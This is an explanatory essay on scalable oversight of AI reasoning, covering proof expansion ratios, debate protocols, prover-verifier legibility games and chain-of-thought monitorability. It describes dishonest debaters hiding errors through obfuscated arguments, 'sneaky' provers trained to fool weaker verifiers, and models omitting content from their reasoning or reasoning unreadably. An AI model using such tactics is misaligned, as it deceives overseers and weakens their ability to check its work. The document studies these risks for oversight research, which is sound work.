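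The translations stay this small only because the files share repeated material. The 2015 project had to introduce sharing of proofs, terms and types to keep the output manageable. *Making Isabelle Content Accessible in Knowledge Representation Formats* (2020) predicts that checking time will be proportional to the size of a proof, but warns that individual proofs may not fit in a checker's memory if encoded naively. *Experiences from Exporting Major Proof Assistant Libraries* (2020) reports that the export from Coq ran out of memory on some very large proofs in the odd-order theorem.

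### Which evidence applies to an overseer

The theorems about explosive growth and the modest measurements are both correct, but they cover different cases. The theorems concern special families of statements, and checkers that lack definitions, lemmas, axioms or important rules. The measurements were made on proofs that people or AI systems wanted to write, using checkers that have all of these. An overseer who can follow definitions and lemmas but needs smaller steps is more like the checkers in the measurements, so a reasonable first guess for mathematics is that arguments lengthen by a factor of about 4 to 50.

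That guess assumes that future arguments will resemble present ones. People publish proofs that other people can follow, which may keep layered lemmas like the safe exponents rare, but AI systems might come to use them more. Tower-like growth requires proofs in which removing one lemma creates another to remove. Aryal found this pattern in 0.8% of mathlib's proofs and 1.9% of OpenAI's, and concludes that none of the collections comes near Boolos's extreme case.

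An argument lengthens much more when the overseer cannot grasp a new concept. The rewrite must replace every use of the concept with its definition, and the length multiplies with each layer of definitions. Suppose an argument introduces five concepts in turn, and each definition mentions the previous concept ten times. Unfolding the last concept then takes 10⁵, or 100,000, mentions of familiar terms. In Boolos's example, an overseer who can't reason about "every inductive property" could never finish reading a proof that avoids the idea, even if every step were small and clear.

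In such cases, teaching the overseer the concept takes much less work than writing the argument without it. The provers needed only a definition of "inductive". If the concept exists only inside an AI system and nobody has put it into words, there is no definition to teach the overseer or to expand in the argument.

An overseer can also leave the proof to a kernel, as in Miranda's proposal, and study only the concepts in the conclusion, but there can still be many of them. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) examines ten AI-generated results from August 2026 whose formal proofs take up 20.6 megabytes. The statements that a person has to check total only 55.6 kilobytes, but they introduce 218 new definitions, about 22 for each result. Four weeks after publication, mathematicians were still arguing over whether the formal version of one result has the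 intended meaning.

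## How a verifier can avoid reading the whole argument

Lean's kernel can check 13 million lines, but it cannot judge whether a contract is fair or a medical study has a serious flaw. Those judgments need a person or a model standing in for one, and an overseer cannot ask people a million such questions for every conclusion. Under the right conditions, debate reduces the number of questions to one, however long the argument is. Someone still has to handle the rest of the argument, and the protocols below differ mainly in who does.

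### Finding one wrong step among a million

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complex for people to judge directly. Their analysis assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed that assumption. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater does little more work than solving the problem requires, and that the verifier does far less.

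One model treats an argument as a procedure of T steps, such as a plan for reviewing medical studies. Some steps are mechanical, and others ask a question that needs human judgement. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, predict how a person would answer these questions, and only the verifier asks real people.

In the basic protocol, Alice claims that the procedure ends in "yes" and Bob disputes it. The procedure's "state" at any point is everything needed to continue from there, including all notes still in use.

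1. Alice gives the state halfway through the disputed steps.
2. Bob picks the half that contains an error.
3. They repeat this with the chosen half until one step is left.
4. The verifier checks that step, asking a person if it needs judgement.

Take T = 2²⁰, or 1,048,576 steps, and suppose that Alice's account first goes wrong at step 700,000.

| Round | Disputed steps | Alice gives the state after step | Is it right? | Bob picks |
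|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1,048,576 | 524,288 | yes | second half |
| 2 | 524,289 to 1,048,576 | 786,432 | no | first half |
| 3 | 524,289 to 786,432 | 655,360 | yes | second half |
| 4 | 655,361 to 786,432 | 720,896 | no | first half |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 20 | 699,999 to 700,000 | 699,999 | yes | second half |

After 20 rounds only step 700,000 is left, and the verifier sees that it is wrong.

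If Alice is lying, changing the story along the way does not help, because the disputed stretch always begins with a correct state and ends with a wrong one. If Alice gives a correct middle state, this is true of the second half, and if Alice gives a wrong one, it is true of the first. Bob can run the procedure to find out which half to dispute. If Alice is honest, every state is correct, so the last step passes whichever halves Bob picks. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

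The verifier needs at most one human judgement but also has to read about 20 states. That could be about 20 pages if each state fits on a page, and far more if each contains long notes.

Rewriting an argument for a weaker verifier multiplies T, but the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of T. An expansion ratio of 50 adds about six rounds and no human judgements, but it increases the debaters' work about fiftyfold.

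### The stronger theorems

The verifier can avoid reading the states if the rules allow cross-examination, which lets it question separate copies of the debaters and read only parts of what they wrote. Alice then writes out all T steps, Bob names one that is wrong, and the verifier reads that step and the few earlier entries it depends on.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits the verifier has to read in such a debate. For a computation made of s logic gates, each with two inputs, the verifier reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits. With 2²⁰ gates, that is 23 bits: 20 for the number of the gate Bob disputes, one for the output Alice claims for it, and two for its inputs. No protocol can do much better in general, since any function that depends on all n bits of its input requires the verifier to read at least log₂ n bits. These results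 assume debaters with unlimited computing power. They show that the amount of reading grows slowly with the size of the computation, but they don't measure how long the reading takes, and a person needs much longer to judge a sentence than a gate.

The table gives the main theorems from the 2023 paper, without constant factors. The variable l is the length of the longest question put to a person.

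| Debate about | Assumptions | Human judgements | Verifier's time | Honest debater's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a T-step procedure, by halving | fixed human answers; states of size S | constant | S log T | T log T |
| a T-step procedure, with cross-examination | fixed human answers | constant | l log T | T log T |
| the same | varying answers; K-Lipschitz procedure | K² | K² + l log T | K²T log T |
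| a solution that can be checked in T steps, with cross-examination | fixed human answers; Alice has a solution | constant | l log T | T |
| the same | varying answers; K-Lipschitz check; Alice has a solution | K² | K² + l log T | K²T log T |

The rows with varying answers allow for disagreement between people. Suppose Alice, while reviewing studies on caffeine and learning, says that three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in one study. If Bob disputes this, the verifier asks a sample of raters, and Alice loses if the share who find a clear flaw is too far from three quarters. The honest side wins at least three fifths of such debates, and repeating the debate raises that share.

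A procedure is K-Lipschitz if shifting the probability of each human answer by at most δ shifts the probability of a final "yes" by less than Kδ. Any T-step procedure satisfies this for some K on the order of T, but the theorem saves work only if K is well below √T, which is about 1,000 in the example. It therefore helps little with procedures in which many small errors add up.

The constant factors matter too. In the published protocol, the verifier samples the disputed step 192 × (150K)² × ln 100 times, which is about 20 million times for K = 1. That number does not grow with T, but it is still about 19 times the number of steps when T = 2²⁰. A practical version would need much smaller constants.

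In the last two rows, Alice first proposes a solution, such as a research plan with a justification, and the debate is about whether it passes the check. The times do not include the work of finding the solution.

All five theorems assume that the argument can be written so that a person could judge every step, and that the debaters can predict those judgements accurately. They also assume that the person judges the disputed step correctly or, if different people would give different answers, that those answers are right overall. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if people are consistently wrong about some questions.

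### When neither debater can find the error

T is the number of steps in the version of the argument a person could check, which may be much longer than the AI's own reasoning. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up post from 2024, gives the example of a model that has learned a shortcut from its training data. A version of the model's reasoning that people could check might need about as many steps as there are items in that data, in which case even an honest debater could not write it out.

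Expanding only the disputed step would take much less writing. Suppose an argument has 1,000 large steps, each of which takes 1,000 small steps to spell out. The full version has a million small steps. If Alice writes the 1,000 large steps and then spells out only the one that Bob disputes, she writes 2,000 steps in all.

This saving requires Bob to know which large step to dispute. In the halving protocol, Bob can find out by running the small steps, but a large step may be a claim neither debater knows how to check.

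Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* (2020) that when people debated physics problems under their rules, a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, although neither could say where. They call this an obfuscated argument. One of their illustrations uses RSA-2048, a very large number known to have prime factors that nobody has published. A dishonest debater who says it has none can claim that there are no prime factors below some number X and none above it. One of the two claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without knowing something about the factors.

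They also show how to hide an error among as many claims as one likes. Suppose Alice has to defend a false statement F. She picks a statement P that both debaters consider equally likely to be true or false, and claims both "P" and "if P, then F". If P is false, the first claim is false and the second is true, because logic counts an "if … then" statement with a false condition as true. If P is true, only the second claim is false. Either way, exactly one claim is false, and Bob has no idea which.

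Alice can split both claims again in the same way, using new statements. After 20 rounds of splitting, there are 1,048,576 claims, and exactly one is false. Bob chooses between two halves 20 times, as in the halving protocol, but now he has to guess each time, so his chance of reaching the false claim is one in 1,048,576.

The judge cannot easily tell an obfuscated argument from an honest one by checking steps, because almost all the steps in the obfuscated argument are correct too. An honest debater who says "there is an error, but I can't find it" also sounds just like a dishonest debater who says the same about a sound argument.

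Greater length makes this worse. If one of n steps is wrong, the verifier has to check half of them for an even chance of finding the error. When every step is essential, the verifier also has to be more certain of each one as the argument gets longer. To be 90% sure of all the steps, if they are independent, the verifier has to be 99.65% sure of each one in a 30-step argument and about 99.99% sure in a 1,000-step argument. Barnes and Christiano found that judges of honest arguments with only a few dozen steps often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable.

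Smaller steps are easier to check, but a longer argument has more steps that could contain an error. If Bob can check every small step, the only drawback of the added length is more computing time. Otherwise, expanding the argument may help a dishonest Alice more than it helps the judge.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a debate can be trusted if the argument is small enough to be searched in full for a single error, or robust enough that only many errors could overturn it. The doubly-efficient protocols depend on a full search, because an honest Bob checks all T steps. Most later proposals depend on robustness.

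The 2024 post describes one exception, a test for bluffing. If Alice claims to know that a number has no factors in some range, Bob can multiply two secret primes and ask a fresh copy of Alice the same kind of question about the product. If the copy cannot answer, that suggests Alice was bluffing. The test works for factoring, but for some other problems Bob cannot efficiently make up a question whose answer he knows.

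### Estimating where the error might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the error. A faulty definition made the theorem in the first version wrong, so this description follows the corrected version of July 2026.

1. Alice, the prover, divides the claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is.
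3. Alice picks a subclaim to continue with, and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. Alice divides that subclaim, and Bob gives new estimates. Alice gains points if they differ from the old probability in the direction Alice predicted, and loses points if they differ in the other direction.
5. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

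Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can answer that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. This gives each subclaim a 90% probability of being true, which is consistent with Bob's view that the main claim is false. To score, Alice would have to know where Bob's probabilities are wrong, which Alice doesn't know either.

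A dishonest Bob can use the same trick against a correct argument. If the conclusion requires all ten subclaims, Bob can deny it while giving each subclaim a 90% probability, which leaves Alice only small errors to point to. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments. A division into subclaims is ρ-stable if, whenever the answer to each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.

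For example, suppose the claim is that most studies find a drug effective. If two thirds of them do, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 do, a single error would overturn it, so ρ is 50.

In a mathematical proof, every step is usually essential. A claim that needs all q of its subclaims has ρ = q, the worst case. After d rounds, an honest Alice is guaranteed an average reward of only about 1/ρᵈ, so training takes on the order of ρᵈ debates to produce a useful signal. Repeatedly halving a chain of 2²⁰ essential steps gives ρ = 2 and d = 20, so ρᵈ is 2²⁰, the number of steps in the chain. Stability therefore saves no work on proofs, the kind of argument that provides the best measurements of expansion.

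The theorem guarantees that honesty earns Alice a minimum reward against any Bob, provided Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and the argument is stable. It also guarantees that for every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob with somewhat more computing power who prevents Alice from gaining, on average, from wrong answers. Bob's extra work grows with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in a round. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so each round can have only a few subclaims.

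This guarantee is weaker than the one for doubly-efficient debate. It holds on average over many questions and may fail on a particular one. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Its method for constructing one needs the true answers, so training would have to find such a Bob some other way.

If Alice has only an unstable argument for a true claim, Alice loses. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) say this makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, because it then gives no answer instead of a false one. They add that the protocol would not be very useful if many of the relevant questions lacked stable arguments.

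In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) use simpler rules to obtain a guarantee for each individual question. Alice divides the claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob either wins by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors, or picks a subclaim at random to continue with. Suppose Alice claims that two thirds of the studies are favourable, when at most half are. At least a quarter of the studies she calls favourable are then not, so picking one of them at random exposes the lie at least one time in four.

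Over d rounds, the chance of exposing a lie is at least 1/ρᵈ. With 99 subclaims per round, ρ = 4 and five rounds, the full argument has about 9.5 billion claims at the lowest level. A single debate still has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of exposing a lie, and about 5,000 debates, each ending with one human judgement, would expose it more than 99% of the time.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions. If the best way of dividing the argument has sensitivity ρ in each of d rounds, finding a false subclaim takes on the order of ρᵈ queries. This total includes the debaters' own predictions of human answers. The result is therefore compatible with doubly-efficient debate, in which the verifier asks one question but the debaters go through every step.

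### One prover and a random sample

Debate exposes a false claim only if the second system is willing and able to argue against it. In *How to Avoid Debate*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) suggest that this may be unrealistic and drop the second debater. A single AI system, the prover, has to convince the verifier that it carried out a procedure correctly.

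Complexity theory has methods for checking a proof without reading all of it. The PCP theorem, from the 1990s, shows that a mathematical proof can be encoded so that a verifier who reads just three random bits has a meaningful chance of noticing that the proof is wrong. These methods require every step to be defined mathematically and precisely, and they fail in general when some steps rely on a black box such as human judgement. If the result depends on every answer from the black box, the verifier has to check them all.

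Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the procedure is ε-robust, meaning that its result stays the same even if a fraction ε of the answers are wrong. One of their protocols works as follows:

1. The prover runs the whole procedure and records every question and answer.
2. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, so that it cannot change the record later.
3. It gives a short cryptographic proof that the recorded answers lead to the claimed result.
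4. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, and people check the answers.

With ε = 1%, people check 200 answers, whether the record contains ten thousand or ten million. If more than 1% of the recorded answers are wrong, the sample has at most about a 13% chance of missing all of them, and repeating the protocol reduces this risk. If at most 1% are wrong, robustness guarantees that the result is still correct, so a few errors hidden in an obfuscated argument cannot change it.

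This protocol protects only against provers with realistic computing power. Another version protects against any prover, but the number of questions it needs also grows with the number of layers in which later questions depend on earlier answers. If the answers come from a low-degree polynomial instead of a person, one question is enough and the procedure does not need to be robust. A database can be written as such a polynomial, but there is no reason to think human judgement has that form.

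Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy, such as asking several people and taking the majority answer, could make many tasks robust. Simple repetition does not make a chain of essential steps robust. If a procedure puts each of 1,000 essential questions to 101 people, changing 51 of the 101,000 answers can still reverse one majority and therefore the result. The procedure tolerates only about 0.05% wrong answers, so people would have to check about 4,000 answers, more than the original 1,000 questions. Which realistic oversight tasks are robust enough remains an open question.

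### Who bears the expansion

| Protocol | Who does the extra work | Must the full human-checkable argument exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Halving | both debaters run all T steps | yes, as a computation, but Alice gives only about log₂ T states |
| Cross-examination | both debaters run all T steps, and Alice writes them out | yes, in writing |
| Prover–estimator | Alice expands one path per debate; Bob spends extra computation on estimates | not in writing, but an honest Alice must be able to answer any subclaim |
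| Random choice of subclaims (Li and colleagues) | the debaters follow on the order of ρᵈ log n paths, where n is the length of the problem statement | not in writing, but an honest Alice must be able to divide any claim correctly |
| Single prover | the prover runs and records the whole procedure | yes, as a record from which the verifier sees a sample |

Only the prover–estimator protocol and its successor avoid producing the whole argument, and they save work only when the conclusion still holds despite some errors. The single prover needs a complete procedure that the verifier can specify in advance, even if the verifier is too weak to run it. Chen and colleagues leave open how to handle tasks that people cannot describe in this way.

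Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest in the prover–estimator paper that when an argument combines mathematics with evidence, debaters could prove the mathematical subclaims in Lean and debate the rest. People would still have to confirm that each formal statement matches the subclaim used in the debate.

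## Rewriting for human readers and small language models

Most debates end with a person judging a step written in ordinary prose. The writer can't use a proof checker's kernel to test whether such a step is small enough, and readers differ in how much they need spelled out. Mathematicians faced this problem when they had to check an important proof that was too terse for most of them to follow.

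### Three expositions of Perelman's proof

The Poincaré conjecture states that if every loop in a finite three-dimensional space without an edge can shrink to a point, the space is a three-dimensional sphere, apart from stretching and bending. Grigori Perelman proved it in three preprints posted in 2002 and 2003. His proof uses the Ricci flow, an equation introduced by Richard Hamilton that tends to even out the curvature of a space over time. Where the flow breaks down, Perelman cuts the space along thin necks, caps the ends and restarts the flow.

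Perelman's first preprint, *The entropy formula for the Ricci flow and its geometric applications*, introduces the main new ideas. It says one argument "is not hard to make rigorous; the details are left to the reader". The second, *Ricci flow with surgery on three-manifolds*, deals with the cutting and restarting. It also corrects slips in the first, including an overlooked case, and withdraws one claim as unjustified but irrelevant to the other conclusions. The third, *Finite extinction time for the solutions to the Ricci flow*, gives a shortcut to proving the Poincaré conjecture.

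Tao notes in *Perelman's Proof of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2006) that Perelman often compressed steps that would take more than a page into a few lines. Experts knew how to fill in most of them, but a few took real effort, and for several years it was not entirely clear whether the proof was complete. After three teams released detailed expositions in 2006, Tao considered it certain that the original argument was essentially complete and correct. The expositions were not fully independent, because early notes by one team, Kleiner and Lott, had influenced all three.

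| Exposition | Preprints covered | Printed pages | Expansion ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleiner and Lott | first two | 269 | about 4 (estimated from pages) |
| Cao and Zhu | first two | 328 | 5.2 (characters) |
| Morgan and Tian | all three, in part | 568 | 7.3 (characters) |

The character counts include the codes for formulas. The first two preprints have about 182,000 characters, and all three have 203,000. Kleiner and Lott's *Notes on Perelman's papers* (2008) fills 269 journal pages. The first two preprints would fill about 63 pages if set as densely as Cao and Zhu's article, so the notes are a little over four times as long.

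Much of the extra text is background. Cao and Zhu (2006) wrote *Hamilton-Perelman's Proof of the Poincaré Conjecture and the Geometrization Conjecture* for graduate students as well as researchers, and aimed to make it essentially self-contained. About 170 of the 360 pages in their revised version largely present earlier theory, much of it Hamilton's. Without those pages, the ratio falls from 5.2 to about 2.8. They also replaced some of Perelman's steps, in one place proving a weaker claim that is still sufficient and in another using their own approach. Their text therefore confirms the theorem more directly than every step of Perelman's proof.

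*Ricci Flow and the Poincaré Conjecture* was written to reach a wider audience, and Morgan and Tian warn that experts may find some points "overly elaborated". Background takes up 90 pages of the online version, and removing it lowers the ratio only to about 6. This is still an underestimate, because the book leaves out the parts of the second preprint that are needed only for the geometrization conjecture, a broader statement about three-dimensional spaces. The book for the widest audience therefore expands the argument most, as one would expect if weaker readers need smaller steps. This is weak evidence, because there are only three books and they differ in scope and style.

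The growth is also very uneven. Morgan and Tian's chapter on the third preprint is 72 pages long, roughly ten times the length of the original. In one sentence of that preprint, Perelman cites "an elementary argument" for a fact about two curves that bound a ring-shaped surface of small area. Morgan and Tian devote about 14 pages to a lemma about such surfaces that appears to establish the same fact.

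The ratios for these books are close to the factor of about 4 typical for proof assistants, although their readers were trained mathematicians. The preprints were much terser than the textbooks people usually formalize, so the similarity doesn't mean that a mathematician needs as much detail as Lean does. If someone formalized one of the books and it grew fourfold again, the formal text would be about 17 to 29 times as long as the original preprints, not counting any background missing from the library.

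### Training a model to write for a weaker checker

Three teams of specialists needed about three years to expand Perelman's argument. An AI system could do this kind of work much faster, but training it to get answers right may make its writing harder to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues observed this in models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family (*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, 2024). When they rewarded a model only for correct answers to grade-school word problems, its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways. The solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct.

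The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones. Accuracy fell furthest on problems that the model itself could not solve reliably, where checking matters most. The added length didn't help the checkers because it consisted of further solutions and odd phrasing instead of smaller steps.

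To counter this, Kirchner and colleagues used a prover–verifier game. The prover is a strong model that writes solutions, and the verifier is a much smaller model that estimates how likely a solution is to be correct. Each round has two phases:

1. The researchers train the verifier on correct and incorrect solutions from earlier provers.
2. They train the prover in two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that do so.

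The sneaky solutions then become training data for the next verifier, so a trick that worked in one round is less likely to work in the next. Ideally, the helpful prover's solutions would all be correct, and the verifier would accept all of them and reject every incorrect solution that a prover of the same kind could write. Real models only approach this ideal. As the rounds went on, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find convincing wrong solutions.

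In the main human study, 75 participants made 15,983 judgements. They judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly as the rounds went on. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as those from before the training, and many more of them were correct. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that training against a small model had also helped people.

The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this kind of loss in accuracy a legibility tax. OpenAI says the helpful prover's accuracy improved half as much as that of the model trained only for correctness, which implies a starting accuracy of roughly 40%.

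In one of OpenAI's examples, Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as Aliya, and Aliya is 3. The original model gave the father's age as 45 in about 22 words. After one round of training the solution took about 91 words, and after five rounds about 70, so the expansion ratio was about 4 and then 3. The prover added Aliya's age, which the original solution leaves out, and the purpose of each multiplication, but no new mathematics.

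The human evidence on solutions meant to mislead is much weaker. It comes from a pilot study in which ten people had one minute to judge each solution. They judged the sneaky prover's solutions less accurately in later rounds, but they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. The wrong solutions in the larger study were mistakes by provers meant to give correct ones.

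### Verifiers that are too weak or too strong

The method worked only when the verifier was much weaker than the prover, but not too weak. The researchers measured each model's strength by the computation used to train it before the game began.

| Verifier's computation relative to the prover's | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | unstable training, weak provers and poor legibility |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/63 | training worked as intended |
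| equal | accurate provers, but poor legibility and no gain in the verifier's robustness |

With the smallest verifier, the prover's answer to the question about Shawna's father began with repetitive sentences about "useful notations" and "useful concepts", and ended with a total of 385 dollars. The added text contained nothing a checker could use. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that checking may be impossible for a verifier this limited. A verifier as large as the prover may instead fail because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a similar model. The researchers could not rule out that better training settings would have fixed either problem.

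Within the workable range, larger verifiers were harder to fool. The researchers trained new sneaky provers to attack each verifier in several ways. After the initial round, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with 1/100 of the prover's computation. Some attacks still succeeded against a verifier with 1/1,000 of the prover's computation until the fourth round.

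Unlike a kernel, a verifier that reads prose can learn to judge style instead of checking steps. In the first round, the helpful and sneaky provers came to write so differently that a very small model could tell them apart almost perfectly. Since most helpful solutions were correct and most sneaky ones wrong, a verifier could have scored well just by recognizing the writer. By the last round, the small model could tell them apart little better than chance. Under a different reward scheme, the two styles stayed easy to distinguish throughout, and the verifiers did not become steadily harder to fool.

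### Separating the solution from the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suspected they had overestimated the legibility tax. Their prover had to find the answer and explain it in the same text, so it could not use rough notes that might have helped. They suggested training a second model to turn the first model's working into a clear justification.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried this on a similar set of grade-school problems. They first trained a solver for correct answers, then froze it. A translator received the problem and the solver's working, and had to rewrite the working so that it was easy to check and ended with the same answer. A sneaky translator also received the true answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one. A smaller verifier learned to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

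The faithful translator received a fixed penalty if it changed the solver's answer or if the verifier scored its text below the average of several attempts. If the text scored above average, the translator received a reward when the solver's answer was right and a penalty when it was wrong. Training therefore required the true answer to every problem, as it had in OpenAI's experiment. An overseer would not have true answers to the questions on which it most needs help, and would have to hope that the translator's training carried over to them.

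Kim and Lee also prove a theorem about an idealized version of the game, in which the verifier fixes its strategy and the translators respond as well as they can. The game is in equilibrium exactly when the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier accepts every correct translation while rejecting every incorrect solution. At equilibrium, the translator passes on the solver's mistakes, and the verifier has to catch them. The theorem does not guarantee that training reaches this equilibrium.

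On 1,024 test problems, the results were as follows:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Older method, as rerun by Kim and Lee | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so translation barely reduced accuracy. This is good evidence that a model can restate its solutions without becoming worse at finding them. The translator could easily keep the answer, though, because its prompt included the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it.

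The gap between 57% and 22% is a poor measure of the legibility tax because Kim and Lee changed the older method's models, prompts, reward and training algorithms. They also stopped in the fourth round because the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's scores. They say the method's accuracy may have suffered largely because it had no room to reason before writing its solution.

Kim and Lee report that the translations generally became shorter and more structured as training continued. In their printed example, a librarian lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the solver takes about 120 words to find the total, 168. The translator's first version takes about 196 words and its eighth-round version about 95, so the expansion ratio falls from about 1.6 to 0.8.

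The shorter translation leaves out the addition that decides the answer. It gives 42 books for the first day, calculates 3 × 42 = 126 for the second, and then gives the answer as 168 without adding the two. The sneaky translator's version from the same round contains the same two steps but gives the answer as 126. A reader who checked the written calculations would find no mistake in either version, so they would have to notice the missing addition to tell which answer was right.

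"Faithful" also means very little here. The prompt calls for the solver's reasoning, but the reward depends only on comparing the final answers. A translator could replace the solver's argument with a different one without losing reward, much as Lean may accept a proof that doesn't follow its source.

Kim and Lee ran no human study and judged the gain in legibility from samples. They used easy problems and small, old models. The solver and translator came from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model released in 2023, and the verifier had 1.5 billion parameters. In a preliminary test with a verifier a third of that size, legibility improved little. The experiment does not show whether a translator can make a long, difficult argument checkable by a much weaker reader.

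### Smaller steps and the checker's own mistakes

Neither experiment varied only the size of the steps. Training also changed the wording, the layout and how often the text repeated the question, so smaller steps may not be the only reason human accuracy improved.

Kirchner and colleagues tested piece-by-piece checking by having GPT-4 rate short portions of the sneaky prover's wrong solutions. Over the rounds, the average rating rose, but the lowest rating within a solution stayed very low. The provers had learned to surround a flaw with sound reasoning, but GPT-4 could still see the flaw when it judged that portion separately. A reader who skims is more likely to miss such a flaw than one who examines each step. However, GPT-4 was far stronger than the small verifiers, so a weak checker might have missed the flaw even when checking each step.

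Whether smaller steps help depends on two kinds of mistake. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects a correct step with probability a, misses a wrong step with probability m, and accepts an argument only if every step passes. If the mistakes are independent, the checker accepts a sound argument of n steps with probability (1 − a)ⁿ, and an argument with one wrong step with probability m(1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹. The table uses invented values for an argument of 10 large steps rewritten as 40 small ones.

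| Version | a | m | Accepts a sound argument | Accepts a flawed one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 large steps | 2% | 40% | 82% | 33% |
| 40 small steps, both mistakes rarer | 0.5% | 10% | 82% | 8% |
| 40 small steps, only missed errors rarer | 2% | 10% | 45% | 5% |
| 40 small steps, only false alarms rarer | 0.5% | 40% | 82% | 33% |

The rewriting clearly helps only in the second row. In the third, the checker rejects more than half of all sound arguments, because false alarms at a steady rate per step add up over 40 steps. In the last row, the checker reads four times as many steps for no benefit. The checker will keep accepting sound arguments as often as before only if its rate of false alarms per step falls about as fast as the number of steps rises.

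A time limit makes the trade-off harsher. At 240 words a minute, a person can read 180 words in the 45 seconds that OpenAI allowed. That is enough to read Shawna's 70-word solution twice with some time left to think, but not enough to read the 196-word translation of the library problem once. If the checking time stays fixed, expanding an argument further leaves less time for each step, and both kinds of mistake may become more common.

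## Reasoning that has no written derivation

An expansion ratio compares the length of a rewritten argument with that of the original, so it is undefined when an AI system reaches a conclusion without writing an argument. Suppose a chess network recommends a move for White without searching ahead. If the move forces checkmate in five, a checkable argument exists, because someone can list White's answer to everything Black might do. With about 30 legal replies at each of Black's four turns, the list has at most about 30⁴, or 810,000, lines of play. If the move gives White a better position but no forced mate, the only complete argument would be a search to the end of the game, which no computer could finish.

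Each recommendation is a single move. An overseer needs to know the size of the smallest argument the checker would accept, but cannot infer it from the length of the output or the effort that went into it.

### How much current models do without writing

Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a language model can make only limited progress in a single step of computation. On a hard problem, it therefore writes down an intermediate result and reads it back as input for the next step. An overseer can read this written reasoning, called a chain of thought, and expand any steps that are too large.

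Models can now solve harder mathematics problems without writing any working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the UK AI Security Institute's tests of this ability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while the best of the models tested earlier could only solve problems that would take about 6. The model's output may be a single number, although a checkable solution could fill a page.

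In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) measured how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they can control what it contains. Models that predict text better before any further training also reason better without writing, and some changes in architecture help too. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, can give it more control over its written reasoning, as can training on text that other models produced. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. Ordinary progress in training is therefore enough to reduce how much of a model's reasoning an overseer can read, even if nobody wants the model to hide anything.

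A chain of thought can also omit the decisive step, and expanding the rest will not recover it. AISI told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning, and recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网科技 notes that the models were following explicit instructions and that AISI gave no figures for ordinary use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

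The lack of a written derivation matters less in competition mathematics, because a model can write a proof afterwards and a kernel can check it, even if the proof is unrelated to how the model found the answer. The harder cases are conclusions that nobody knows how to prove this way.

### Knowing whatever the computation knows

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Paul Christiano (2019), one of the researchers who proposed debate, tries to define an overseer that could handle these cases. He calls the property it needs ascription universality. Roughly, the overseer must be better informed than any computation up to a certain size, whether or not the computation produces a written derivation.

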